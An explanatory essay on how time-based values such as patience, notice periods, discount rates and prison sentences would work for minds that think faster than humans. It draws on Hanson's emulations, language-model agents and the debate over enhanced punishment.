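# Patience, Deadlines and Other Time-Based Values in Agents That Think Faster Than Humans

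## What it means to think faster, and which values contain a time

Many human values involve a length of time. Patience means tolerating a delay, a deadline is a point on a calendar, boredom sets in after long enough at the same thing, and courtesy includes giving a colleague a fair while to reply before going ahead alone. People don't need to specify how fast the person waiting thinks, because all humans think at roughly the same speed. But a computer program with human-level abilities could in principle do years of thinking in one human day, and "a fair while" would then mean very different things depending on whether one counts the hours or the amount of thinking.

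The question matters for AI safety because some of the habits that make an AI system safe to work with involve waiting, such as asking before acting and leaving people enough time to object. Philosophers have approached it through emulations, hypothetical software copies of particular human brains that could run at different speeds. Engineers now face a smaller version of it with language models, which write much faster than people talk.

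### Three clocks

The *speed-up factor*, k, is how many times faster an agent thinks than a human. Humans have k = 1. An agent with k = 1,000 does 1,000 days' worth of human thinking, or about 2.7 years' worth, in one day.

*Wall-clock time* is what an ordinary clock measures, and humans, machines and the physical world all share it. *Subjective time* is wall-clock time multiplied by k, counted only while the agent is running. Here it measures only how much thinking fits into a period, though the name suggests that the agent feels time pass.

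| Wall-clock time | k = 50 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50 seconds | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 minute | 50 minutes | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 2 days | 42 days | 14 months |
| 8-hour night | 17 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 1 day | 50 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| 1 week | 11.5 months | 19 years | 192 years |

Dividing a subjective duration by k gives the clock time. At k = 1,000, a subjective year takes less than nine hours and a subjective ten-minute pause takes 0.6 seconds.

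Language models need one more clock. A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Token time* is its count of tokens, or of turns in a conversation, and this is the only passage of time it registers without outside help. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, wrote the link between the two clocks as

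T_wall = T_tok × V

where V is the number of seconds per token. For the model's own output V is fairly steady. At 50 tokens per second V is 0.02, and a 3,000-token answer takes a minute. For the user's messages V can be almost anything: someone may brood for twenty minutes over a six-word reply, or paste in a whole report in a second, and the model receives only the tokens. So a model could in principle work out how long it has been writing (in practice models have a poor sense of duration, as a later section shows). It has no way to work out how long it has been waiting unless someone puts the time into the text.

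### Rates, durations, points and rhythms

A value or norm is *time-indexed* if its content includes a duration, a rate or a point in time. "Give people time to object" is time-indexed because it requires some amount of time, even if nobody has specified how much, whereas "Tell the truth" works the same at any speed. It helps to distinguish four kinds of time-indexed values, because they behave differently when an agent speeds up.

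A *rate* is an amount of change per unit of time. The most important rate here is the discount rate, which measures how much less someone values a reward the later it comes. Someone who values $100 today and $110 in a year equally has a discount rate of 10% a year. For an agent that thinks faster than humans, that year could mean a calendar year or the time it takes the agent to do a year's worth of human thinking.

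*Durations* are plain lengths of time, such as a prison sentence, a month's notice on a flat, or the ten minutes someone waits for a late friend.

A *point* is a position on the shared calendar, like a tax deadline or the departure of the 9:14 train. Thinking faster does not move a point, but it lets an agent do more thinking beforehand, so a deadline that feels tight to a person may leave a fast agent the equivalent of years to think.

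Other time-based values involve recurring *rhythms*, such as the weekly day off, the need for sleep, and the restlessness that follows too many hours of the same task. Some of these probably depend on body chemistry and some on how much thinking a person has done since the last break. In humans the two change together, so there has been little reason to ask which one a given rhythm depends on.

Everyday rules often mix the kinds. "Reply by Friday or I'll assume you agree" sets a point in time, but it is fair only if the duration until Friday is long enough for the other person to reply at the speed they work.

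### Rescaled, anchored or distorted

Suppose an agent with ordinary human values starts thinking 1,000 times faster. A time-indexed value may keep its size in subjective time. Call such a value *rescaled*. Two weeks' notice would then shrink to about 20 minutes on the wall clock. The person with the 10% discount rate, sped up in this way, would want about $130 tomorrow in place of $100 today, because a wall-clock day would contain 2.7 subjective years.

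The value may instead be *anchored*, meaning that it keeps its size in wall-clock time. Two weeks' notice still lasts two calendar weeks, during which the agent does about 38 years of thinking. The agent will still wait a calendar year for the $110, even though that is a thousand subjective years.

Whether a time-based value should be measured in clock time or subjective time depends on what the value is for. A notice period on a flat gives the landlord time to find another tenant. Landlords and tenants need weeks to do that however fast the departing tenant thinks, so 20 minutes' notice is useless. A coffee break is for the worker's own mind. If a fast mind needs breaks at all, it presumably needs them after a certain amount of thinking, and it could reasonably object to working through 1,000 subjective days between one morning's coffee and the next.

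The remaining possibility is that the value no longer serves its purpose. A value is *distorted* if it follows neither clock consistently, or if it follows one when its purpose requires the other. An agent that checks for a reply ten times and then gives up is distorted in the first way, because it might wait an hour on a slow server and a few seconds on a fast one, and nobody chose either figure. The 20-minute notice period is distorted in the second way, because it follows one clock consistently but is useless as notice. Since "distorted" is a judgement about purpose, it can also apply to a value that is rescaled or anchored.

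### Agents that think while they wait, and agents that do not

Which of these things would really happen depends a good deal on how the agent works. Two designs matter here.

A *brain-like AGI* is an artificial general intelligence that uses the brain's own learning and motivation algorithms. It would have innate drives, as people have hunger and curiosity. It would also learn and run continuously, so it would think while it waits. If it thinks 1,000 times faster than a person (k = 1,000) and someone takes ten minutes to answer its question, it will have done about a week of thinking by then. In that time it could get bored, have second thoughts, or persuade itself that it already knows the answer.

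A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by searching the web, editing files or running code. A surrounding program, the *harness*, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results as text. The model computes only while it is taking in or producing tokens, which Wang and colleagues call its active state. The rest of the time it is in standby. prerat's *The Window is One Work Week* compares the wait for a user to cryogenic suspension, with the model "instantly teleported to the future" when the reply comes. The model does no thinking during a wait, whether it lasts ten minutes or ten days, so impatience cannot build up. Often the harness does not pass on how long the wait was. The table of conversions above applies to a language model only during its turns.

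Whether a model is suspended while it waits depends on the harness, though. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, the model can ask a question in the coding tool Codex and continue with work that does not depend on the reply. If the user does not respond, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for input on consequential decisions. An agent that works this way thinks during the wait. Something in the system must also set how long a silence lasts before it counts as no response, and that threshold is a time-indexed norm of the kind at issue.

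### How fast current models are

Estimating k for a language model requires a human speed to compare it with, and prerat uses speech. People talk at around 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second. If a word counts as one token, a model that writes 50 tokens a second is 20 times as fast. This gives only a rough size for k, because words often take more than one token, people think plenty of things they never put into words, and models read their input much faster than they write.

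*GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists output speeds of 52 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 79 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both at their highest effort settings. The firm gives a top speed of 69 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Compared with human speech, these 2026 models have a k of roughly 20 to 30.

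OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a faster service that runs an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens per second, or k = 300. (prerat's post gives 150 for that speed, which is an arithmetic error.) An Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra followed by October. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026), writing for NVIDIA, which makes the chips, put it at up to eight times the standard speed. A model would have to write 2,500 tokens per second to reach k = 1,000.

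The same arithmetic applies to a model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. prerat takes 200,000 tokens as a usable size. At speaking pace, that is a little over 20 hours of talk, or about one working week for a person who manages five focused hours a day. A model fills the window in about an hour at 50 tokens per second and in under five minutes at 750. Because the window is a fixed amount of text, this "week" automatically takes less clock time as the model speeds up.

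This doesn't mean that the agent finishes its work 20 or 300 times sooner than a person, partly because tasks differ in how many tokens they use. In the tests behind Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model needed 3.1 minutes per task at its lowest effort setting and 19.2 minutes at its highest. It wrote at nearly the same speed (49 and 45 tokens per second) but produced far more text at the highest setting. OpenAI has since released a successor that, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gets better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens, so it could finish a task sooner without writing any faster.

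Those minutes cover only the time spent generating text. Artificial Analysis leaves out overhead and the delay before the first token, and that delay can matter. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* reports that the delay grows with input length, and that for the GPT-5.6 models each further stretch of text adds more delay than the one before.

The larger gap comes from everything outside the model. A program takes as long to compile for an AI agent as for a human programmer, and so do the tests that check it. On simulated office computer tasks, where the agent has to click and type its way through ordinary software, OpenAI estimates roughly 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Computer engineers have a formula for this situation, Amdahl's law. If generating text takes up a share p of a job, and that part becomes s times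 faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a 30-minute coding job with 10 minutes of writing and 20 minutes of compiling and testing. An eightfold faster model cuts the writing to 75 seconds and the job to a little over 21 minutes, which is a speed-up of 1.4. Even an infinitely fast model could not get past 1.5.

### People in slow motion

Andrew Critch, who has spent years explaining AI risk inside and outside universities, found that a video conveys the difference in speed better than a number does. He shows people a slow-motion clip of a railway platform where the people barely move, and for long stretches it could pass for a still photograph. He tells viewers that this is what humans look like when slowed down by around 100 times. One viewer checked the filming speed (1,300 frames per second, played back at 50) and concluded that the true figure was closer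 to 26. If anything, the lower figure makes the clip more relevant, because current language models produce words about 26 times as fast as humans speak.

Critch thinks digital minds could eventually run 10 million times faster than people, because transistors switch about 10 million times faster than brain cells fire. Such a mind would experience 10 million years in one calendar year, and humans would seem to it about as lively as plants or rocks.

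That figure is shaky, because a thought takes far more than a single switch of a transistor. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated that special-purpose chips might run a model one to two million times faster than a brain, but only with some 2,400 times the hardware that one running copy of GPT-4 was rumoured to need. Critch's argument does not really depend on a speed advantage in the millions, however. If machines lost all but one part in 100,000 of their advantage, they would still be 100 times faster, and humans competing with them would get about four days of thinking for every year the machines got.

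The stronger objection in the replies to Critch is that nothing else speeds up. Faster thinking in the program that steers a drone does not make the drone fly faster, and flying at 100 times its normal speed would take at least 10,000 times the energy, since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Any step that needs a human runs at human speed. Others replied that these limits are less reassuring than they sound. A fast agent could hold thousands of phone calls at once and think over every sentence before saying it, and if people slow agents down, the agents that find ways to do without people will get ahead of those that do not.

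For values such as patience, the objection matters more than the argument it was aimed at, because it shows how much of its time a fast agent would spend waiting. Suppose a job takes a human eight hours of thinking and eight hours of waiting for other people and machines. An agent that thinks 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) finishes the thinking in 29 seconds, but the waiting still takes eight hours. That is 11 subjective months, or 99.9% of the job, compared with half for the human. A brain-like AGI would have to live through those months with whatever patience its designers had given it, while a language model in standby would skip them.

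## Human minds copied into software and run at different speeds

Emulations are the simplest case, because the computer speeds up every process in the copied brain by the same factor. Boredom, forgetting and irritation at a late reply all set in after the same amount of thinking as before. Someone who could tolerate a ten-minute delay as a human can still tolerate ten subjective minutes, even if far less time passes on the clock. Speeding up an emulation therefore rescales, in clock time, any time-based value that depends only on the brain.

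*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), gives the most detailed account of a society of such minds, which he calls ems. He assumes that engineers can scan a brain, copy it and run it at many speeds, but don't understand it well enough to redesign it. He applies standard economics to this scenario. Factories can make workers as fast as they make machines, so the population grows rapidly, wages fall close to the cost of the hardware, and the economy doubles about once a month. Biological humans can no longer earn wages, so they live off their investments. Hanson also expected ems to arrive while other AI was less than halfway to human abilities. That forecast looks wrong now, but his reasoning about speed doesn't depend on it.

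### Why a thousand times human speed

A brain does many things in parallel, so doubling the number of processors can make an em run about twice as fast. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times faster or slower than a human. An em running at 1,000 times human speed (a "kilo-em") costs 1,000 times as much per day as one at human speed and does 1,000 times as much thinking. An hour of an em's thought therefore costs the same at any speed in that range, so something other than hardware prices must determine how fast ems run.

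On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson explained his estimate of 1,000 times human speed by the length of a career. He thinks minds grow inflexible with experience, so an em can no longer compete with younger workers after roughly a subjective century. An em running 1,000 times faster than a human experiences 83 subjective years in a month, about one career per doubling of the economy. Slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended.

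Emulated minds, or ems, that run much faster than humans have more difficulty meeting others at a distance. Humans react in about a tenth of a second, and a virtual meeting feels natural if signals can make the round trip in that time. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the other person can be at most 15 kilometres away. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) extends the calculation to 16 million times human speed, where the limit is about one metre. Fast ems therefore need to be close together, on expensive land in city centres.

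In the forum thread *Video Robin Hanson uploads economics 101*, some commenters questioned an example from another of Hanson's talks. Hanson had described a firm with 256 workers and 64 line managers at human speed, plus one boss who runs 21 times faster and replaces the 21 managers above them. The commenters asked why the firm wouldn't instead employ 16 workers, 4 line managers and a boss, all at 16 times human speed, who would do the same work in the same time but need memory for only 21 minds instead of 321. The replies were that fast ems need more expensive sites, and that most tasks have a set time, with little reward for finishing much sooner. The second reply works for steering a supertanker, which a slow mind can do. It works less well for writing software, where nothing outside the team sets the pace, and Hanson expects firms in a software race to run at top speed. So the figure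 of 1,000 is best read as a rough average that rests mainly on the career argument.

### Bodies, days off and teammates

A kilo-em with a human-sized body would take about 17 subjective minutes to reach for a cup. Hanson's solution is a smaller body. Human limbs can swing back and forth about ten times a second, which matches our reaction time, and shorter limbs swing proportionally faster. An em at 16 times human speed would feel at home in a body a sixteenth of human height, and a kilo-em in one about a millimetre tall. *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay by Hanson (1994) on the same scenario, describes ems 7 millimetres tall that run at 260 times human speed and live among tiny trees, under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day. Hanson guesses that about 80% of ems' work would take place in virtual offices, so most ems wouldn't need any of this.

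Ems would run even faster during leisure. An em could experience a full day off and be back at work two minutes later, which would suit anyone waiting for them. Like a coffee break, the day off would still serve its purpose because the em would experience its full length.

Speeding up one colleague at a time is harder, because teammates have to wait for each other. If one runs eight times faster than the other, an answer that takes the slower one five minutes is a 40-minute wait for the faster one. Hanson therefore expects ems to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times the one below, and these clusters to become social classes with the fastest at the top. Bosses would be fast, and their subordinates would speed up temporarily for meetings. In the big labour markets, employers would copy whole teams at once and later end or retire them together, so that friends stay at the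 same speed.

### Slow retirement

An em (a human mind copied into software) who can no longer compete can retire to a slower speed instead of being switched off. Running at a thousandth of working speed costs about a thousandth as much, so a kilo-em, who works at a thousand times human speed, could retire to human speed. Events around it would then seem to happen faster.

There is a limit to how much this saves. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, sets out the reasoning. Computing costs fall as an em slows down, but the memory that holds the em's mind costs the same at any speed:

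cost = (computing cost at human speed × k) + memory cost

Once the two terms are about equal, slowing down further saves little. Hanson based his figure for the slowest sensible speed on estimates of how much memory and computing a brain needs. His middle figure was about a ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. At the middle figure, the history of the universe would last about a subjective year.

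Retirees also depend on the outside world staying peaceful, and events there unfold in calendar time, whatever speed the retirees run at. Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two. A kilo-em could fit at least ten careers into that time. A retiree at human speed would experience it as a year or two, and one at a thousandth of human speed would experience it as between 9 and 18 hours.

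### What interest rates look like to a fast mind

Suppose a person discounts the future at 3% a year. Copy this person and run the copy at k = 1,000. If the discount rate is rescaled, it still applies per subjective year, and a calendar day now holds 2.74 of those:

1.03^2.74 − 1 ≈ 8.4% per calendar day

An economy that doubles every month grows by about 2.3% a day. Assume for simplicity that savers earn this growth rate. To a human it's a fantastic return, since $100 becomes about $410,000 in a year. But a subjective year at k = 1,000 takes only 8.8 hours, and in 8.8 hours the same investment grows by

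1.023^0.365 − 1 ≈ 0.8%

The fast copy wants a return of 3% per subjective year to make waiting worthwhile, but the market pays less than 1%, so the copy spends or borrows instead of saving.

| Speed (k) | Return the mind wants, per calendar day | Return the market pays, per subjective year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | about 410,000% | lends |
| 50 | 0.4% | 18% | lends |
| 281 | 2.3% | 3% | indifferent |
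| 1,000 | 8.4% | 0.8% | borrows |
| 8,000 | 91% | 0.1% | borrows |

Hanson made the general point in 1994 that interest rates look smaller to fast minds, so they find investing less attractive if their values stay the same. He added that if fast minds could also make wealth grow faster, in proportion to their speed, market interest rates would rise to match. The economy would have to double every eight or nine days for the kilo-em in the table to start saving.

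By the time he wrote *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson considered it a myth that faster minds would do much to speed up growth. He based his estimate of growth partly on how long factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment, which is weeks however fast the engineers think. Speeding up a mind by a factor of k therefore raises its discount rate per calendar year, but the interest rate depends mostly on how fast factories can produce equipment, so the gap between the two rates widens as k rises.

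### Lending between speeds

Slow minds would naturally lend to fast ones. Commenters reached this conclusion in *Do you know how many lives lost to measles one corpsicle costs?*, a forum thread that began with the question of whether money does more good when spent on freezing a few people for later revival or on saving thousands from measles. They reasoned that fast minds would be "in hock" to slow ones, and that biological humans could live on the interest.

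A one-month loan of $100, repaid with $200, is attractive to both a human lender and a kilo-em borrower. The lender doubles their money in a month. The kilo-em experiences that month as 83 years, and at a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, the $200 repayment is worth only about $17 to it when it takes out the loan.

In Hanson's scenario, a kilo-em earns far more per day than a slow em but also costs far more per day to run, and its wages barely cover that cost. So the reassurance in the thread that fast borrowers can afford the interest, because they probably earn more, doesn't fit this scenario very well. Borrowing makes more sense as an investment, as in the 1994 essay, where investors lend ems the price of a new brain and body and the new copy repays the loan from its wages.

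Another commenter doubted that very fast and very slow minds would deal with each other directly. The slow party can't keep track of which borrowers are creditworthy, and the fast party lacks the patience for slow deliberation, so there might be layers of intermediaries, each lending to the next faster one. Hanson's description of the retirees supports this. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares them to ghosts, who watch and judge the working ems but respond slowly and have little influence.

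The lender must also trust the borrowers' whole society over a long stretch of its history. Bryan Caplan, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib, assumed that each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing the humans' property, and calculated a risk of about 40% per human year. That result implies about 100 em generations in a year. At k = 1,000, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 generations and the risk would be 18%. Either risk is alarming for a pensioner, but neither defeats the case for lending, because the return over the same year is several thousandfold. The larger worry is that humans who live entirely on their investments could lose everything at once.

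### Changing speed to change what the future is worth

Someone in the thread asked whether to discount by "sidereal" time, meaning the calendar, or by subjective time. For example, an em who lives 1,000 subjective years at k = 1,000 lives its whole life in one calendar year. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that life is worth about 995 undiscounted years if the discount follows the calendar, but only about 100 if it follows subjective time.

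The same commenters noticed that, under subjective discounting, anyone who can change speed can change how much the far future counts. To an em who stays at k = 1,000, a million dollars due in one calendar year is worth much less than a cent today. If the em slows to human speed for that year, the same million is worth about $971,000. A frozen mind would not discount it at all. One commenter advised adjusting your speed to get the best discounted rewards.

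Whether this is sensible depends on what the reward is for. If the em is waiting for something to enjoy personally, sleeping through the wait is as reasonable as sleeping on a long flight. But if the money will pay for measles vaccines, the children who need them wait just as many days however fast the em runs. An em who cared less about those children after a processor upgrade would be making a mistake, so discounting that concerns other people, if it is justified at all, should be tied to calendar time.

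Risk limits the trick even for private rewards. Part of the reason to prefer money now is that the bank may fail or a war may break out, and such dangers don't slow down when the em does. If h is the yearly risk of losing everything to outside events, the discount rate per subjective year becomes roughly

pure impatience + h/k

If h is 50% a year, which fits an era expected to last about two years, the second term is 0.05% at k = 1,000 and can be ignored. At human speed it is 50%, which far exceeds the 3% from impatience. Another commenter objected to including risk in the discount rate, because real risks rise and fall and a fixed rate distorts them. That is a good reason to calculate the risks separately, but they still count against slowing down.

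A copied person may not discount by subjective time. One commenter thought people discount by calendar time, and that this explains why so few care about being frozen and revived in the distant future. The evidence is weak, since most people also doubt that revival would work. But people learn to reason about dates and contracts as well as feeling impatient, and an em would understand "payable in one year" to mean a calendar year. The calculation in the table is most reliable for felt impatience, which comes from the brain's own processes.

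### Longer lives and longer plans

A rival view is that patience depends on how long an agent expects to live. It came up in replies to *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a forum post arguing that very fast civilisations would turn inward. At a million times human speed, each calendar year of a space voyage lasts a million subjective years, and the post concludes that the travellers would always have something better to do. One reply was that a mind living a million times longer could be more patient. Another proposed that a machine's natural discount rate depends on its expected lifetime and on how far ahead it can predict anything useful, and has little to do with how much it can think in a day.

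The two views agree about Hanson's ems if each em plans only for its own career. Experience wears ems out, so running them faster shortens their working lives in calendar time. At k = 1,000, a subjective century lasts about five weeks, so the lifetime view also gives such an em a short calendar horizon. The views differ for a mind that doesn't wear out and whose main dangers come from outside. Such a mind could run a thousand times faster and still have good reason to plan for the next calendar century.

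Other commenters thought it was a mistake to expect impatience. A machine whose goals require a long wait can wait, and a person bored with watching a bullet cross the room could sleep for a few milliseconds. This is easy to arrange for an em, since slowing down saves money. Slowing down helps less if the em has to stay alert for something that might happen at any moment.

### Who gets copied

The discussion so far assumes an average human, but lenders and employers would choose whom to copy. In a 1994 essay, Hanson predicts that this would quickly shift values towards those of minds whose choices bring their line of copies the best long-term financial return. An em who discounts at 8.4% a day in an economy that grows 2.3% a day runs down its wealth, while a more patient rival doubles its wealth every month. *The Age of Em* accordingly describes a hard-working culture with a long-term outlook,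 where clans do much of the financial planning instead of individuals. Each clan is made up of all the copies of one person and can outlast any member's career. Rescaled impatience might therefore describe the first ems better than later ones.

Caplan thinks selection would go much further. He asks why employers who can choose from all of humanity wouldn't copy the most robot-like people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In a shorter follow-up, Econlib (2016), he calls it silly to talk about the love lives and religion of ems. Hanson accepts part of this. His ems are unusually conscientious and work about 12 hours per subjective day, but he also expects them to fall in love, gossip and pray, because he thinks the human mind is too tangled to take apart. If Caplan is right, we can infer little about how ems would behave from typical human patience and boredom, because employers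 would have picked the rare people who don't much mind dull work or long waits.

Caplan also asks why owners would rely on character to motivate ems when they could threaten them with pain. Hanson answers that advanced industries rarely use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked hard for fear of execution. Caplan's objection is fair, because Hanson's argument relies on workers being free to leave, and ems might not be. An em that met its deadlines out of fear would look patient or punctual from outside, whether or not its values had changed.

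Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so it would then double every seven or eight. To fit one career into each doubling, ems would need to run only 11 to 13 times faster than humans. Any kilo-ems would find saving even less attractive, because their investments would take about 7,500 subjective years to double.

### What stays on the wall clock

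Hanson's ems live almost entirely at their own speed because their surroundings run at that speed too. They don't need meals, their simulated sun can rise as often as they like, and their friends run on the same kind of hardware. A single fast mind in the human world would have none of these advantages. At k = 1,000, if it had a body that needed food or charging every five hours, it would go seven subjective months between meals or charges. A colleague who took an hour's lunch would be gone for six subjective weeks. Sandberg (2019), a study of the value of such speed-ups, lists this loss of synchrony among their drawbacks.

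*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay about a fictional room where time runs fast, suggests how a person might experience being sped up. A student could come out a few weeks later by the outside calendar with a dozen degrees, but would have spent the best years of their life in something like a prison cell. Only the people waiting outside would save time, because the student would still live through every year.

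## A prison sentence for a fast mind

A prison term means the same thing for everyone only if everyone thinks at the same speed. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload (their word for an emulation) that is sentenced to four years in prison for a crime, and ask whether those should be calendar years or subjective years. At k = 1,000, the upload would experience four calendar years as 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would pass in about 35 hours.

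Bostrom and Yudkowsky offer a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time as an example of what an answer could look like. It says that when the duration of an experience "is of basic normative significance", "it is the experience's ...". They don't argue for the principle.

The rule applies only when the duration belongs to an experience and matters in itself, not just for what it brings about. An hour of toothache qualifies, but the three hours that paint needs to dry do not. A prison sentence qualifies only in part, because courts send people to prison for several reasons at once.

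Bostrom and Yudkowsky also warn against mistaking everyday rules for basic moral truths. People may have as many children as they like, and society supports children whose parents can't. These rules are compatible because humans take years to raise a child, but they would conflict if an upload could copy itself in minutes. "Four years for burglary" looks like a similar rule, since it depends on burglars, victims and guards all experiencing time at the same rate.

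### What the four years are for

People who think offenders deserve to suffer, or to lose their liberty, care about what the offender experiences, so under the principle the upload should serve four subjective years. But part of a prisoner's loss happens outside the cell. A human prisoner misses four of a child's birthdays and comes out to a changed world, whereas an upload whose family lives at human speed misses a weekend.

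Prison also protects other people, and that protection is measured in the subjective time of the people at risk. Locking the upload up for 35 hours gives biological humans 35 hours of safety, but it gives uploads running at k = 1,000 four subjective years of safety.

Deterrence depends on what a would-be offender expects, so the relevant time is the offender's subjective time. Deterrence grows much more slowly than the length of a sentence, because people discount the future. At the 3% per subjective year used earlier for emulations, 4,000 years in prison weighs only about nine times as much as four. Delay matters far more. If a human court takes six months to reach a verdict, an offender at k = 1,000 who is free in the meantime has 500 subjective years before the punishment starts. At 3% a year, a punishment that distant has less than a millionth of its full weight, so deterring fast minds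 would probably require fast courts. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) describe a case where no sentence would be long enough. Copies of a mind might willingly sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and the law might then have to target that goal or whoever made the copies.

Reform depends mostly on subjective time, because the prisoner needs it to learn a trade or think about the crime. Counsellors would have to run at the prisoner's speed, since an hour's session with a human would last six subjective weeks, and a sentence of four subjective years would end before the next weekly appointment. A sentence of four calendar years would be too long. After 4,000 subjective years, the prisoner may have forgotten the burglary and have little in common with the person who committed it.

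Punishment also shows the victim that the state took the crime seriously. A human victim who meets the burglar in the street on Sunday is unlikely to be comforted by hearing that he served four subjective years. People who grew up among uploads might learn to read 35 hours as four years, much as travellers learn to convert foreign prices. Until then, a sentence meant to serve this purpose has to be measured in the victim's time.

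Running the prisoner at human speed, so that four calendar years are also four subjective years, would satisfy nearly all these purposes at little cost. But if the prisoner's friends stay at k = 1,000, they will live through 4,000 subjective years during the sentence, so it would also be a form of banishment.

### Asking what a duration is for

The same reasoning was used in the simpler cases of the notice period and the coffee break, and it gives a test for any norm that specifies a duration. The test is to identify what the duration is for and which process achieves that purpose, then measure the duration by that process's clock. Thinking is measured by the clock of whoever has to think, and events in the shared world are measured by the wall clock. A norm with several purposes may need more than one duration.

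Some purchases come with a 14-day cooling-off period, during which the buyer can cancel. As with the two weeks' notice, for a buyer at k = 1,000 this would last 20 minutes on the clock if measured in subjective time, or 38 subjective years if measured by the clock. *Some Things Just Take Time*, a programmer's essay against hurrying everything, gives two reasons for such periods: people need time to think about what they are doing, and doing something right once proves little if they will have to keep it up.

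Twenty minutes is enough for a fast buyer to think a purchase over. But a resolution that has lasted only 20 minutes has hardly been tested, however much thought went into it, because most temptations and setbacks come from outside. Buyers also use the two weeks to try the goods, ask a friend or see the next bank statement. So a fast mind could reasonably have a 20-minute cooling-off period for a magazine subscription and a calendar period for a mortgage. A human buyer needs the same amount of time however fast the seller thinks.

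A promise to reply within a week is for the benefit of the person waiting, so if that person is human, it means a calendar week, however fast the promiser thinks. A human who makes the same promise to an upload at k = 1,000 is asking it to wait up to 19 subjective years, and might suggest that it pause until the reply comes.

### A thousand years in one working day

In August 2013, the mother and stepfather of four-year-old Daniel Pelka received life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, for murdering him after starving and beating him. In *Enhanced punishment*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, the philosopher Rebecca Roache called this "almost laughably inadequate" and listed ways technology could make such sentences harsher. One was to upload the prisoner's mind and run it a million times faster. The prisoner would then serve a thousand-year sentence in about eight and a half hours,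 and a few more hours would allow centuries of rehabilitation.

Roache doubted this would ever be feasible. Nobody knows whether scanning a brain would move the person into the computer, kill them or only copy them. If it only copied them, the state would be punishing a newly made mind.

She also discussed ways of altering a prisoner's sense of time. In a later interview quoted in Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs*, she imagined a pill that makes someone feel they are serving 1,000 years. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that a drug can make time seem slow, or make the mind jump faster from thought to thought, while the brain's basic operations run at about their usual speed. By their definition, a prisoner on the pill, unlike the upload, would serve an ordinary sentence that seemed long.

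Many readers took all this as a recommendation. The New Atlantis complained that Roache had argued for the idea at length and offered only cursory, practical points against it. Roache added a note to the post saying that she didn't advocate these punishments. In *The future of punishment*, she explained that she was working with her colleagues Anders Sandberg and Hannah Maslen on a paper about the ethical issues such technology might raise.

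Other critics addressed the proposal itself. One reader, David Wallace, observed that whips, racks and starvation diets already exist, and that Britain doesn't use them because it thinks it wrong for the state to inflict so much suffering. If that is right, new technology is irrelevant. Roache replied that there may be a gap between today's severest sentences and inhumane treatment, which technology could fill. That is plausible for a somewhat harsher prison, but a thousand-year sentence seems far too severe to fit in that gap.

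Davies (2014), in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, argued that speeding up a prisoner's mind would be torture. Nothing outside could keep up, so the prisoner would be alone with their thoughts. At a million times human speed, a guard's one-second greeting would last more than eleven days. A simulated prison running at the prisoner's speed would solve this isolation, but Davies expected a thousand years of simulated hard labour to do severe psychological damage as well.

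More years may not make a punishment worse. Another reader noted that most prisoners prefer life in prison to death, so extra centuries might be a benefit. Roache herself later asked, in remarks that Afflictor reprinted, whether a 300-year sentence for someone with a greatly extended life would be harsher or milder than today's life sentences.

The objection closest to the test above came from a law blog. *Robot Ethics* (2013) complained that Roache treated prison as retribution and ignored containment. After a sentence of eight and a half hours, Daniel's parents could have been free within a day, while his sibling was still a child, unless the state then exiled them to a simulated world, an option Roache mentions. Sandberg, commenting under Davies' post, thought that protecting the public and reforming offenders were more plausible reasons for punishment than retribution, and that extra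 suffering helps with neither.

### Whether subjective duration matters morally

If the principle is wrong, a thousand subjective years in eight and a half hours might be little worse than a night in a police cell. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom defends the principle for desires. If someone pauses an upload for a century and keeps its state in memory, its desires don't become more important during the pause. A slow upload is equivalent to a fast one that pauses after every step of its computation. So if pauses add nothing, the desires of a slow upload and a fast one that go through the same steps should count equally, even though the slow one takes longer. Bostrom also gives an example without computers, in which a man who wants to be king can't strengthen his claim by sleeping dreamlessly for thousands of years.

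The argument also applies to pleasure and pain. In *Sentience and clock speed*, a forum thread started by Tomasik (2011), several people agreed that only the computation matters. Tomasik wrote that if a happy experience takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally however quickly they run.

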